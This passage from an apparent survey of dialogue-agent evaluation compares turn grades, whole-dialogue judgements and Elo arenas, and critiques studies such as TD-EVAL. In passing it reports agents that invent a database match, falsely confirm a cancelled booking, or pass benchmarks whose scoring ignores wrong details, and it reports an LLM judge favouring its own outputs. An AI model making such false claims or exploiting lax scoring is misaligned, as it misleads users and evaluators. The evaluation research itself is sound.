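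With this design an agent can correct its own mistake unprompted, but a correction by the user is more awkward. If one agent books Thursday and the other Friday, the message "No, I said Friday" goes to both, and the second agent has to respond to a complaint about something it didn't do. For agents that handle bookings or refunds, separate conversations about the same task are a better test of how they recover from mistakes, even though the user's messages will differ.

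### Which method tells agents apart

A method is more sensitive if it finds a real difference with less data. Li and colleagues argued that comparing whole dialogues is more sensitive than grading them, but their evidence is mixed.

One study compared seven chatbots and human speakers in conversations where each speaker plays an invented character. The 28 pairings gave a consistent ranking, with humans first and no cycles. The study then checked its results against grades that earlier papers had published for some of the same models. On a second task, in which one speaker knows a lot about a topic, comparisons found a significant difference in 8 of 10 pairings and grades in 6. When raters judged how engaging the chatbots were in the character task, grades found a difference in 5 of 9 pairings. Comparisons found one in only 3 when the chatbots had talked with people, but in all 9 when they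 had talked to themselves.

Conversations between a bot and itself take less human effort to collect, but they can give misleading rankings. A model from the company Hugging Face beat a simple baseline 55 per cent of the time when raters read its conversations with people, but only 26 per cent of the time when they read its conversations with itself, because it quickly broke down without a human to keep the conversation going. The other models ranked in the same order in both settings.

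Finch and colleagues found the opposite of what Li and colleagues had argued. They had 46 students hold 400 conversations with four chatbots, each with about 15 turns. Trained outside raters then judged the conversations in four ways: grading each reply, grading each whole dialogue, comparing pairs of dialogues, and marking whether each reply showed a specific behaviour, such as contradicting an earlier statement or ignoring the user. The first three methods covered the same eight qualities, including consistency, relevance and overall quality.

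Four chatbots make six pairs, so each of these three methods could detect up to 48 differences. Using 32 dialogues per chatbot, Finch and colleagues found the following numbers of significant differences at the 5 per cent level.

| Method | Significant differences, out of 48 | Median minutes per dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Turn grades | 26 | 19.9 |
| Dialogue grades | 18 | 2.8 |
| Paired dialogues | 6 | 4.4 |

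Thirty-two matches are very few, so this result is weak evidence against head-to-head comparison. By the formula for two agents, 32 decisive matches give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap only if it is at least about 170 Elo points, which corresponds to a win rate of 73 per cent. Turn grading had far more data, about 480 replies from the same 32 dialogues, though replies within a dialogue are not independent. Turn grades also took about seven times as long per dialogue as dialogue grades, so an evaluator with a fixed budget could collect many more whole-dialogue judgements instead.

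Li and colleagues reused conversations because they were in short supply. Two chatbots with 100 conversations each give 10,000 possible pairs, and judging a pair takes only the time needed to read it. But as with matches that share a task, these comparisons add less information than the same number of comparisons between new conversations.

Finch and colleagues also asked which judgements best predicted the verdicts of the students who had held the conversations. The behaviour marks did best overall, and outside raters' paired comparisons did worst. For most qualities, raters agreed no more on paired comparisons than on grades, but they did agree more on overall quality. That exception fits the argument that people can more easily say which of two conversations is better than put a number on one, though raters may be agreeing on something other than what the user experienced.

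When raters marked self-contradictions reply by reply, they found significant differences between 5 of the 6 pairs of chatbots, compared with 2 when they graded the consistency of either turns or whole dialogues. A rater who reads the earlier conversation and looks for a specific fault can find it in a single reply. Many per-turn scores may therefore be weak more because the question is vague than because raters judge one turn at a time.

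Finch and colleagues suggest that grading whole dialogues may be the most cost-effective way to measure overall quality, with behaviour marks added to explain the result.

### From turn grades to a verdict on the whole

Researchers who study user satisfaction have examined how ratings of single turns relate to ratings of the whole conversation. In the largest such study, *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations*, Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues (2020) collected 3,129 dialogues with Amazon's Alexa, containing 20,167 turns. Experts rated every turn from 1 to 5, and the users rated the dialogue when it ended.

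In one example from the study, an assistant booking a cab asks for a pick-up time and then asks the user to confirm a $50 ride. Each of these turns gets a 5. The user says no and asks to cancel, but the assistant replies that the booking is confirmed and charges the card. That turn gets a 1. The per-turn average is 3.7, but the dialogue as a whole gets a 1.

Bodigutla and colleagues trained a model to predict the users' grades from the dialogues and to learn how much weight to give each turn. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with the users' grades, compared with 0.63 for an earlier model whose inputs included the plain average of predicted turn grades. The improvement is only weak evidence for unequal weights, because the confidence intervals overlap and the new model differed in other ways. In one 12-turn example, the learned weights ranged only from 0.073 to 0.090, compared with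 0.083 for equal weights. The poor turns had slightly more weight than the good ones.

The study also used different graders for turns and dialogues. Experts graded the turns and users graded the dialogues, so some of the disagreement between turn and dialogue grades may be disagreement between the experts and the users. The researchers found the users' grades noisier.

In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022) had the same raters grade individual replies and whole conversations. They used 40 conversations in which one person recommends films to another, and asked raters to treat the recommender as the system. Five raters per conversation first graded three of the recommender's replies for relevance and interest, then graded the whole conversation on a new page, without being able to go back.

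The turn grades explained 58 per cent of the variation in raters' overall impressions. Grades for the whole dialogue, such as whether the recommender understood the user and completed the task, explained 83 per cent. Adding the turn grades raised this only to 84 per cent. But the raters gave the dialogue grades and the overall impression together, so a general feeling about the conversation probably influenced both. The turn grades were also at a disadvantage because they covered only three replies and measured different qualities.

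Raters often found a conversation satisfactory overall despite a bad turn. Of the replies they considered irrelevant, 43 per cent came from satisfactory conversations, compared with 96 per cent of relevant replies. Raters also found 64 per cent of the conversations they called inefficient satisfactory. In their comments, they wrote that they did not mind extra turns as long as the user ended up with a good suggestion.

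This is some of the best evidence that people forgive early failures, but the failures were mild. Suggesting a film the user doesn't fancy wastes a few seconds, and nothing in these conversations resembles a false booking confirmation, which can waste an evening. The raters were also reading about someone else's search for a film.

### The weight of the last turns

Siro and colleagues also found that a successful suggestion in the final turn affected the overall impression more than earlier success did. About 11 per cent of the raters' comments mentioned success at the end.

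Smith and colleagues found a similar pattern in their grading experiment. Raters marked each of the bot's six replies and then graded the conversation, and the researchers used a regression to predict the final grade from the marks. Marks for later replies generally had larger coefficients, so a good reply near the end went with a higher final grade than an equally good one near the beginning.

Psychologists call this a recency effect, and it is strongest when people judge immediately, as these raters did. People also give extra weight to first impressions, which is called a primacy effect. If recency dominates, a mistake that the agent makes in turn two and corrects in turn five should lower its rating less than the same mistake made in turn five.

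Memory is only one possible reason raters gave later turns more weight. The opening turns of these chats were mostly greetings, which reveal little about a chatbot's quality, so raters had good reason to give them less weight. In a service conversation, the last turns usually determine whether the customer got what she wanted. An evaluator could distinguish between these explanations by asking some raters for their verdict immediately and others a day later, or by placing the same mistake early in some conversations and late in others.

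People may also notice things across a whole conversation that don't show up in any single reply. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *InterMT*, had crowdworkers grade conversations that mix text and images, first turn by turn and then as a whole. Models could give plausible, high-scoring replies and still drift in style or leave out key steps as the conversation went on. When the researchers trained models to predict people's preferences, a model trained on preferences between whole conversations could predict preferences between single turns. The reverse also worked, but less well. They suggest that overall preferences are more stable, while turn preferences depend on context. Automated agents generated these conversations, so they did not involve a real user's goal.

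In *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025), educators compared whole tutoring lessons by two anonymous models. One educator complained that a tutor focused only on finishing the task and ignored the student's larger aim of learning how to think. The published comments favour Google's own model, so they are better evidence of what raters look for than of which tutor was better. An earlier Google study, *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024), had raters grade single tutoring conversations and rank pairs that followed the same scenario. In the rankings, raters significantly preferred the specialised tutor to the general model on four of five criteria and had no preference on accuracy.

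### Newer models, ranked by Elo and by checklist

*MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares Elo ratings with scores for ten models that listen and reply in speech, along with recorded human replies, in conversations of up to three turns. For the Elo ratings, people heard two replies and chose the better one. For the scores, other raters checked each reply against seven to nine yes-or-no criteria. Removing careless work left 1,602 comparisons and 1,599 checklists.

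| Entry | Elo rating | Checklist score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio-Chat | 1049 | 71.9 |
| Doubao | 1037 | 73.7 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 1034 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 1030 | 77.4 |
| Human replies | 1006 | 63.0 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 1001 | 70.8 |
| VITA-Audio | 993 | 68.7 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 983 | 55.7 |
| Kimi-Audio | 973 | 55.2 |
| Moshi | 956 | 37.3 |
| AnyGPT | 938 | 32.8 |

The Elo and checklist rankings agree on the order of 49 of the 55 pairs and have a rank correlation of 0.91. Both have the same four models at the top and the same four at the bottom, with the bottom four in the same order. Four of the six reversals are among the top four models, and the other two involve the human replies, which rank higher on Elo than on the checklist.

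The Elo ratings are less precise than they look. The researchers gave each entry separate ratings for meaning, tone of voice and background sound, all starting at 1000, and averaged them. Each rating is based on about 97 matches with a K-factor of 4. With that K-factor, a rating needs about 120 matches to move halfway to its true value, even if the opponents' ratings don't change. The gaps in the table are therefore too small, perhaps less than half their proper size, and do not predict win rates. Chance also adds a standard error of about 12 points to the gap between two averages, so the 19-point spread among the top four is weak evidence of their order.

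Du and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own data. When two models had nearly equal ratings or scores, collecting more comparisons did little to show which was better, and they trust either method only when the gap is large. That rule is sound for a test of this size, but with thousands of decisive matches per pair, an evaluator could detect smaller gaps, if any exist.

Most models' checklist scores fell from the first turn to the second, and several rose on the third, often with longer replies. Du and colleagues describe this as recovering from an early dip, which here means a higher score rather than a corrected mistake. The user's side was prerecorded, so no user could react to an error or ask for a correction.

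### The question and the people asked

In other recent studies, people judged only whole conversations. Petrova and colleagues ran the largest, with 23,404 participants in Britain and the United States and 28 models, most of them from 2025. In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), participants graded ten-minute spoken conversations, typically 15 to 25 turns long, with seven models. They consistently gave the models better grades for understanding than for overall satisfaction. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants chatted with four models at once for two minutes and then ranked them. Each ranking yields six comparisons from the same person, so the researchers resampled participants to calculate confidence intervals.

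These studies show how much the ranking depends on the question raters are asked, but not how per-turn scores would have ordered the models. Petrova and colleagues asked about four qualities as well as the overall winner. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on all of them, while Grok 3 was second for task performance and reasoning but eighth for communication style. After reading the same two conversations, a rater could easily prefer one model for its reasoning and the other for its style.

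The effect is also large in customer service. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026), listeners judged which computer-generated voices sounded more human and which they would rather talk to. The voice from the company Rime had a 68 per cent chance of beating an average system on human-likeness but 49 per cent on preference, a fall of about 140 Elo points. Google's voice rose from 33 to 49 per cent.

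Rankings also depend on who the raters are. Petrova and colleagues found that a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

Raters declared ties most often on trust, ethics and safety, in 65 per cent of comparisons, compared with only 10 per cent for the overall winner. Most people probably have no occasion to catch a model in a false statement during a six-turn chat on a topic of their choice. A rater who votes at the end of the chat may also miss errors that a real customer would eventually discover, such as a table booked for the wrong day.

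## Simulated dialogues judged by a language model

A user simulator and an LLM judge can replace the human raters in such experiments. In *TD-EVAL*, Acikgoz, Guo and colleagues (2025) used this set-up to grade every turn and to compute Elo ratings from whole conversations for the same agents. They reported that Mistral-Large ranked higher on Elo than its turn scores suggested, and took this to mean that it recovers from its mistakes, but their account conflicts with the paper's results table.

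### An invented restaurant with a perfect score

Older tests of dialogue systems that help users book or find something often score only the finished dialogue, a weakness Acikgoz and colleagues wanted to fix. Many of these tests use MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about restaurants, hotels, trains, taxis and tourist attractions, and score each dialogue with two pass-or-fail measures. Inform checks whether the system offered something that fits the request, such as a restaurant in the right area. Success also requires the system to supply every detail the user asked for.

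In the paper's example, a user asks for a restaurant and the database search finds nothing, but in the second turn the system tells the user that there is a match. Later turns overwrite the false information, and the dialogue scores 100 per cent on both Inform and Success.

The perfect score is defensible if only the outcome matters, because this system corrected the mistake. But the same measures also pass some dialogues in which a mistake is never corrected. The software replaces names and addresses with placeholders before scoring, so a wrong hotel name looks the same as the right one. τ-bench has a related flaw. Its program searches the agent's messages for the required information, so an agent that gives a wrong number can pass if the right one appears elsewhere in its messages.

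A per-turn grader that is given the empty search result can detect the invented restaurant, but averaging shrinks the penalty. The dialogues that people checked for *TD-EVAL* averaged 5.4 turns. In a dialogue of that length, lowering one of three criteria from 5 to 1 for one turn reduces the average score by about 0.25 points. If an agent invents a restaurant in one dialogue out of ten, its overall score falls by about 0.025 points.

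### How *TD-EVAL* scores an agent

Acikgoz and colleagues used 100 MultiWOZ tasks and all 165 τ-bench tasks, which cover retail and airline customer service. Nine models served as the agent, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Current agents are much stronger, so the results are now useful mainly as evidence about the two methods.

GPT-4o played the user throughout, following a simulator called AutoTOD for MultiWOZ and τ-bench's own simulator for the rest. It also graded the turns, compared the conversations, and was one of the nine competing agents.

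To score a turn, the judge received the user's message, the conversation so far, the result of the database search and the agent's reply. It gave three grades from 1 to 5, each with a justification of at most two sentences.

- **Conversation cohesion** is whether the reply is relevant and follows from what came before.
- **Backend knowledge consistency** is whether the reply agrees with the database.
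- **Policy compliance** is whether the agent keeps to the rules of the service. For instance, it should ask the user to narrow a search that returns too many results, and it should not book anything before it has the necessary details.

The turn score is the average of the scores on three criteria. For the Elo ratings, GPT-4o read two complete conversations and judged either that one was better or that they were roughly equal, using a prompt that listed the same criteria. Every agent started with a rating of 1000.

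OpenAI's o1 had the best turn score, 4.49, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Seven of the nine agents have arena results, but o1 does not. Among those seven, Claude had the best turn score, followed by Llama and then Mistral-Large.

### Second place in the text, fourth in the table

The paper contains two sets of arena results. In the text, Claude ranks first with a rating of 1514.42 after winning 571 of 600 matchups, followed by Mistral-Large (1068.67), GPT-4o (1055.40) and Llama (1020.36). In the table, every agent has 1,488 matchups, and Mistral-Large ranks fourth.

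| Agent | Place on turn scores, among the seven | Arena rating in the text | Arena result in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1st | 1514.42 | 1st, 1279.66 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2nd | 1020.36 | Below Mistral-Large |
| Mistral-Large | 3rd | 1068.67 | 4th, 988.89 |

On the table's figures, Mistral-Large lost a place between the turn scores and the arena, so there is no rise for recovery to explain.

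The two sets of numbers probably come from different runs. Each of the seven agents has six opponents, so an agent would play 600 matchups if every pair met once on each of the 100 MultiWOZ tasks. The table's 1,488 matchups come to 248 for each pair, 17 fewer than the 265 tasks in the two test sets combined. The text may therefore describe an earlier run on MultiWOZ alone, and the table a later run on both sets with some tasks missing. This is an inference from the arithmetic, but it fits the project page for *TD-EVAL*, which gives Claude the table's rating of 1279.66 and still includes the claim about Mistral-Large's recovery from local errors.

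Even in the earlier results, Mistral-Large's second place was uncertain. It led GPT-4o by only 13 points, and with seven agents and 600 independent matchups each, the standard error of the gap between two agents is about 18 points.

In the table, Mistral-Large has a higher rating than Llama despite winning fewer matchups (659 against 708). In a balanced round robin, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks agents by their wins, counting a tie as half a win, so Mistral-Large would have needed at least 99 more ties than Llama to rank higher. If the two tied equally often, the fit would put Llama ahead by about 20 points.

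The size of that lead follows from the number of matches. When two agents are nearly even, one rating point adds 1/695 of a win per match. If Llama is D points better than Mistral-Large, it gains D/695 of a win over Mistral-Large in each of the 1,240 matches that each of them plays against the other five agents. The difference is twice as large in each of their 248 direct matches. Their totals then differ by 1,736 × D/695 wins, and setting this equal to 49 gives a D of about 20.

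The most likely cause of the reversal is that Elo ratings depend on the order of the matches. Acikgoz and colleagues describe updating the ratings after every verdict, but they do not report the K-factor or the match order. With K = 32, a 20-point lead would be reversed in roughly two out of five runs. An uneven schedule could also cause a reversal, though the equal totals make that less likely.

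Llama's lead would not be reliable either. With 1,488 independent matchups per agent, its standard error would be about 12 points, and matchups that share tasks are not independent. The evidence supports Claude's first place but does not settle the order of Llama and Mistral-Large. A table of wins, losses and ties for each pair would let anyone refit the ratings so that they don't depend on the order of play.

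### Why second place would not have shown recovery

Even if the earlier result had held up, it would not have shown that Mistral-Large corrects its mistakes, because an agent can do better on Elo than on turn scores for several other reasons. Acikgoz and colleagues did not report how often Mistral-Large made or corrected mistakes.

Policy compliance is one alternative explanation. It makes up a third of every turn score, so an agent loses points each time it lists a dozen restaurants instead of asking the user to narrow the search. A judge reading the whole dialogue may give this breach of policy little weight, particularly if the user books a restaurant from the list. The agent would then rank higher in the arena than on turn scores without having recovered from any mistake.

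Reply length can also make Elo rankings differ from per-turn scores. Smith and colleagues found that longer replies can win comparisons without earning better turn grades, and the arena prompt does not tell the judge to disregard length.

The prompt also has no question about whether the agent corrected a false statement or whether the user got what they wanted. GPT-4o may have taken both into account, but the verdicts alone can't show whether it did.

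Acikgoz and colleagues have released the agents' responses. As a first check, an evaluator could take every dialogue in which an early turn scored 1 or 2 for backend knowledge, see whether the agent later gave the correct information, and compare how often the corrected and uncorrected dialogues won. If Mistral-Large were good at recovering from errors, it would correct a larger share of them than its rivals, and its corrected dialogues would win more often than its uncorrected ones. A stricter test would plant the same mistake in every agent's dialogue, so that no agent has an easier one to correct.

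Simulated users' weaker pushback, which gives agents fewer prompts to correct themselves, is a further complication.

### What people checked

The researchers recruited ten people with graduate-level training in computer science through their own networks to grade simulated dialogues. All ten first graded the same five dialogues. Nine of them then graded ten different dialogues each, for a total of 90 dialogues and 490 turns. They used the same 1-to-5 scale as the judge and also graded each dialogue as a whole.

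The researchers measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It works better than older measures when most grades fall into one category.

| Agreement with human grades (AC1) | Standard metrics | LMUnit | *TD-EVAL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single turns | – | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Whole dialogues | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Whole dialogues, MultiWOZ only | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
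| Whole dialogues, τ-bench only | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.47 |

LMUnit, a competing method, has a model score a reply against questions written in plain language. The standard metrics are Success for MultiWOZ and the pass-or-fail result for τ-bench.

*TD-EVAL* agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. The ten raters' overall agreement on the shared dialogues was 0.56. Most of its advantage over the standard metrics comes from MultiWOZ. On τ-bench the difference is 0.04, based on 36 dialogues. Some of the advantage may also come from the scoring format, because a pass-or-fail metric cannot give a score such as 4.

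The grades were also bunched at the top, which makes some agreement easy. In the first round, nearly 90 per cent were 4s or 5s, so a judge that always gave the more common of those two grades would have matched people at least about 45 per cent of the time. The paper also reports Randolph's kappa, which was 0.52 for *TD-EVAL* on whole dialogues. If the researchers calculated it over all five grades, this corresponds to an exact match about 62 per cent of the time, against 47 per cent for the standard metrics.

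The human ratings did not test the Elo order, because the raters graded dialogues one at a time and never chose between two. The agreement figures therefore don't show whether people would have ranked Mistral-Large above Llama. Ninety dialogues would also have been too few, since detecting a 20-point gap takes about 2,400 decisive matches. Far fewer human comparisons would have confirmed Claude's lead over the rest, because a few dozen are enough to detect a gap of 200 points or more.

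### A judge that is also a contestant

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both rank higher in the arena table than on turn scores. GPT-4o was the judge, and some self-preference is likely because Arena found that LLM judges favour their own responses.

Self-preference doesn't easily explain the rise, because GPT-4o also graded the turns, and a preference for its own replies should have raised both results. It could explain the rise only if it affected comparisons more than grades. This is plausible, because a slight preference can decide a close comparison between two dialogues that would both have received a 5. If it raised GPT-4o's win rate against equally good agents from 50 to 55 per cent, GPT-4o would gain 35 points. In the text's results, only 48 points separate Mistral-Large, GPT-4o and Llama. Still, GPT-4o may hold better conversations than its turn scores indicate.

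Acikgoz and colleagues tried other judges only for the turn grades. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each graded three agents, and the agents ranked in the same order under all three judges. This is reassuring, given that two of the judges were grading themselves. They also had GPT-4o grade the same replies five times and found little variation, but a biased judge can also be consistent. Repeating the arena with Claude or Llama as the judge would show whether the two OpenAI agents keep their places.

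Changing the judge can have a very large effect on a model's rating. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) cites public results from Arena-Hard, which compares each model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. Gemini 2.5 won 79.0 per cent of its matches under one judge and 49.1 per cent under another, a drop of about 236 Elo points that moved it from second place to eighth. The published margins of error were only 2 to 2.5 percentage points because they covered the sampling of prompts, not the choice of judge.

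### Position and length

Many LLM judges favour whichever answer they read first. The effect on Elo ratings depends on how the evaluator orders the conversations. Suppose a judge picks the first conversation regardless of quality in 20 per cent of cases and judges fairly in the rest. Random ordering favours neither agent, but an agent that deserves to win 75 per cent of its matches wins only 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 75 = 70 per cent, which shrinks its Elo lead from 191 points to 147. If one agent always comes first, it beats an equally good opponent 60 per cent of the time and appears to be 70 points better.

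Bias from the order of the answers can be strong enough to make a judge nearly useless. When Kargi and Salinas had Qwen3-32B judge French-language votes from compar:IA, it changed its winner in 46.8 per cent of comparisons after they swapped the order of the answers. A judge that chose at random would do so half the time.

The usual precaution against position bias is to run every comparison in both orders. Kargi and Salinas averaged the two results and recorded a tie if the winner changed. Acikgoz and colleagues do not mention swapping the conversations when they describe their arena, so position bias may have affected the ratings.

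Length bias is harder to correct than order bias. Kargi and Salinas count a preference for longer answers among the well-documented biases of LLM judges, and they could measure it in their own data. Swapping the order doesn't remove it, and a correction for length, as in style control, could penalise agents for recovering from mistakes. An evaluator can at least check whether the winners were usually the longer dialogues. If they were, the evaluator can look separately at matches in which neither agent made a mistake, where recovery can't explain a preference for length.

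*Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* (2025) found that most judges became much less accurate when they had to compare two dialogues on one specific quality. The paper's own evaluator, a small model trained for the purpose, was more accurate on average at this than any of the commercial models tested. Narrow questions, such as which agent handled its mistakes better, may therefore need a specially trained judge, or at least a check against human answers to the same question.

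### Ratings that are too far apart

A language model judge can put agents in the right order and still get the differences between their ratings wrong. Kargi and Salinas had eight models judge recorded Arena matches among 55 chatbots, about 25,000 matches per judge, and compared the resulting ratings with those from human votes. The judges' rankings were close to the human one, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.98, but their ratings were off by 46 points on average. The judges exaggerated the differences by rating strong models too high and weak ones too low.

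On single matches, the judges agreed with people less than half the time, partly because people declared a tie in about 40 per cent of matches and some judges rarely did. When a judge and the people both picked a winner, they agreed in 72 to 78 per cent of cases.

Kargi and Salinas trace the stretching of Elo ratings to verdicts that ignore how much better one answer is than the other. Their judges graded each answer from 1 to 10 on six criteria, such as helpfulness and factuality, and the answer with the higher average won, however small its lead. But when people and a judge both chose a winner, they agreed only 53 per cent of the time if the judge's grades were nearly equal, compared with 85 per cent if the grades were more than four points apart. If a judge consistently grades the better model slightly higher, that model keeps winning comparisons on which human voters would be split.

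Their remedy converts the difference in grades, s, into a probability that people would prefer answer A:

`P = 1/(1 + e^(−β × s))`

The constant β determines what fraction of a win a one-point score difference counts as. Kargi and Salinas estimate it from human votes, leaving out every match that involves the model they want to rate. They then fit the Bradley–Terry model as usual, but with these fractions in place of whole wins.

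For the judge Qwen3.5-27B, β was 0.60, so a one-point lead counts as 0.65 of a win and a three-point lead as 0.86. DeepSeek-V3.2's grades were further apart and its β was 0.36, so the same leads count as 0.59 and 0.75 of a win.

Suppose Qwen3.5-27B scores agent A one point higher than agent B on each of 100 tasks. If each task counts as a full win for A, the record is 100–0 and the Elo gap is infinite. If A instead gets a fraction of a win for each task, the record is about 65–35 and the gap is 104 points.

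The correction reduced the average error across the eight judges from 45.9 to 17.9 points but hardly changed the rankings, with rank correlations moving by at most 0.012. It is therefore useful for estimating how much better one agent is than another, but of little use for checking their order. In *TD-EVAL*, Claude won 571 of 600 matchups judged by GPT-4o. Claude was probably the best of the seven agents, but these results suggest that people would probably have preferred its dialogues less often than GPT-4o did.

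Kargi and Salinas also used split conformal prediction to estimate how far a new model's rating might be from the one human voters would give it. This method sets the width of an interval from the judge's errors on models with known human ratings. Resampling the judge's verdicts can't measure this error because every resample contains the same bias. For intervals meant to include the human rating about 90 per cent of the time, the typical width was 132 to 261 points with whole wins and 74 to 143 with fractional wins, depending on the judge. Even the narrowest of these is wider than the 48-point gap between Mistral-Large and Llama given in the text of *TD-EVAL*.

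These intervals, when calibrated on one set of Arena votes and applied to a newer set, contained the human rating only 71 per cent of the time instead of 90. Recalculating the widths from newer votes raised this to 94 per cent. On the French votes, the fractional wins reduced Qwen3-32B's average error from 62 to 50 points but lowered its rank correlation from 0.81 to 0.58. Qwen3-32B's verdicts often changed when the answers swapped places, so its grades contained little information to calibrate.

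Applying the method to agents would require human votes on whole service dialogues, but the Arena votes are mostly on single replies. The single constant β also can't correct every bias. If an LLM judge is harsher than people are on agents that admit a mistake, β will shrink the penalty along with every other difference, but the judge will still rank those agents too low. Kargi and Salinas note that their method does not remove a judge's preference for models from its own family, for much the same reason.

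### Rating single conversations

Elo ratings can also apply to conversations instead of agents. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) used them in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* to measure how well people comfort someone in trouble. GPT-4o played a person who had, for example, lost a job or a parent, and 968 people tried to offer support. Each of them had three conversations, for a total of 2,904, and each conversation lasted about four minutes and had around 12 messages.

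For each of five scenarios, a language model chose the more empathic conversation in each of 10,000 pairs. Every conversation started with an Elo rating of 1000, and the K-factor was 32. The researchers chose new pairs based on earlier results. A language model also graded each conversation on six behaviours, including whether the person acknowledged the other's feelings and whether they gave unsolicited advice.

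Kumar and colleagues then ran the check that *TD-EVAL* lacked. They took 150 conversations spread evenly over the Elo ranking and had 150 people each make ten choices between two conversations from the same scenario. The ranking from these human choices correlated at 0.85 with the Elo ranking and 0.75 with the ranking by grades. The grades covered whole conversations, so both methods work at the dialogue level. The result fits the view that LLM judges do better when they compare than when they grade, but the human raters were also comparing, which may have favoured the Elo ranking.

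A correlation of 0.85 is high given how little data the human ranking was based on. Each conversation appeared in only about 20 human choices, so the gap between two conversations' Elo ratings has a standard error of more than 100 points.

Part of the reason is that the conversations varied so much. Before any training, people's overall grades ran from −11 to 12, almost the full range of the scale. When two conversations differed by ten points, human raters chose the one with the higher grade 93 per cent of the time. This fell to 73 per cent at five points and 51 per cent, no better than chance, at one point. Dialogues by two competent booking agents would mostly be close in quality, so the judge's order would probably match the human one less well. The contestants were also people, so the judge could not favour its own output.

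Rating single conversations instead of agents lets an evaluator study how judges treat corrected mistakes using dialogues from only one agent, so differences in style between agents can't affect the result. For example, the evaluator could use the database to sort 300 of an agent's booking dialogues into three groups of 100, according to whether the agent made no mistake, corrected its mistake or left it uncorrected. A judge would then compare dialogues across all the groups, and the evaluator would fit a rating to each dialogue and compare the group averages.

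If Kumar and colleagues rated all their conversations, each conversation took part in about 34 matches. At that rate, 300 dialogues need 5,100 matches, which is manageable. Each rating would be uncertain by about 60 points, but this mostly averages out over the 100 dialogues in a group. If the true ratings within a group have a standard deviation of 150 points, the gap between two group averages has a standard error of about 23 points. The test would then have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of about 65 points. A judge would produce a gap of that size by preferring clean dialogues to corrected ones 59 per cent of the time.

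Agents make more mistakes on hard tasks, and hard tasks may lead to worse conversations even when the agent makes no mistakes. The evaluator should therefore run the agent several times on each task and compare only dialogues about the same task. Human raters should also judge a sample of the same pairs, because a language model judge that is too harsh or too lenient on corrections would have the same bias in every match.

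## Tests of recovery from errors

An agent's Elo rating does not show whether it corrects its mistakes, so *TD-EVAL*'s claim about Mistral-Large needed other evidence. Measuring recovery requires finding where a run went wrong and following what the agent did next. Studies that do this suggest that agents often fix a mistake when its effect is visible on the screen, but seldom notice a wrong action that returned a success message.

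### Runs with an error and runs without one

The simplest design groups finished runs by whether the agent made an error and compares the groups' success rates. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) does this for agents that control robots. On average across its benchmarks, agents succeeded in 85.7 per cent of runs with no failed actions, 72.0 per cent of runs with one or two, and 48.5 per cent of runs with three or more.

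These gaps probably overstate the harm errors do, because difficult tasks produce both more errors and more failures. In two of the 12 benchmarks, every run had at least one failed action, so the 85.7 per cent figure leaves out those benchmarks, which may have the hardest tasks.

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) tracked whether agents fixed their errors in 1,259 runs on websites and desktop programs. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every mark. The agents fixed 725 of 1,403 errors without help, typically within two or three steps.

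Among the 727 runs with at least one error, agents completed the task 60.0 per cent of the time if they fixed every error, 18.0 per cent if they fixed only some and 20.6 per cent if they fixed none. The group that fixed only some probably contains harder tasks, because an agent must make at least two errors to be in it, so its low completion rate does not show that partial repair is useless.

On desktop tasks where all three tested models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 64.4 per cent of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 43.8 per cent. The models were fixing different errors, though, and a model that made only obvious mistakes would have a high correction rate even if it were not especially good at recovery.

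### The same error for every agent

Tests of recovery are fairer when every agent starts from the same problem. *ReIn* (2026) gives each agent the same short opening to a τ-bench dialogue, in which the user makes an ambiguous request or asks for something the agent cannot do. *AndroidFlux* (2026) restores a phone to one of 100 saved states. In 72 of them an agent has just made an error, and the other 28 are error-free controls.

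Errors that researchers plant can be too easy to spot, because many show up as a failed call or a missing confirmation. Recovery can also depend on where an error message appears in the conversation, as Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) found in *Same Error, Different Recovery* by showing open models the same messages in different places. When a temporary fault appeared in the usual place, five of six models retried the call no more than 37 per cent of the time, although a retry was the right response.

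*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested recovery from real errors made by agents. The researchers selected 129 errors from the records of ten open models attempting customer-service, tool-calling and app tasks. They restored each situation as it stood right after the error, had up to 12 models continue from it, and varied how much help the models got. A full recovery meant correcting the error, leaving everything else intact and finishing the task. In customer service, the agent also had to follow the rules, make no false claims and tell the user about the error.

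| Help given | Corrected the error, all models | Full recovery, all models | Corrected the error, GPT-6.1-sol | Full recovery, GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 21% | 16% |
| Told that an error had happened | 2% | 2% | 21% | 15% |
| Told where the error was | 2% | 2% | 27% | 16% |
| Given a repair plan | 11% | 5% | 43% | 27% |

Dokme and colleagues proved that 15 of these errors were impossible to fix and found no working fix for another 57. On the 18 customer-service errors with a known fix, GPT-6.1-sol fully recovered from 13 when it had a plan. Each model had only one attempt per error and level of help, and it usually continued a conversation that another model had begun.

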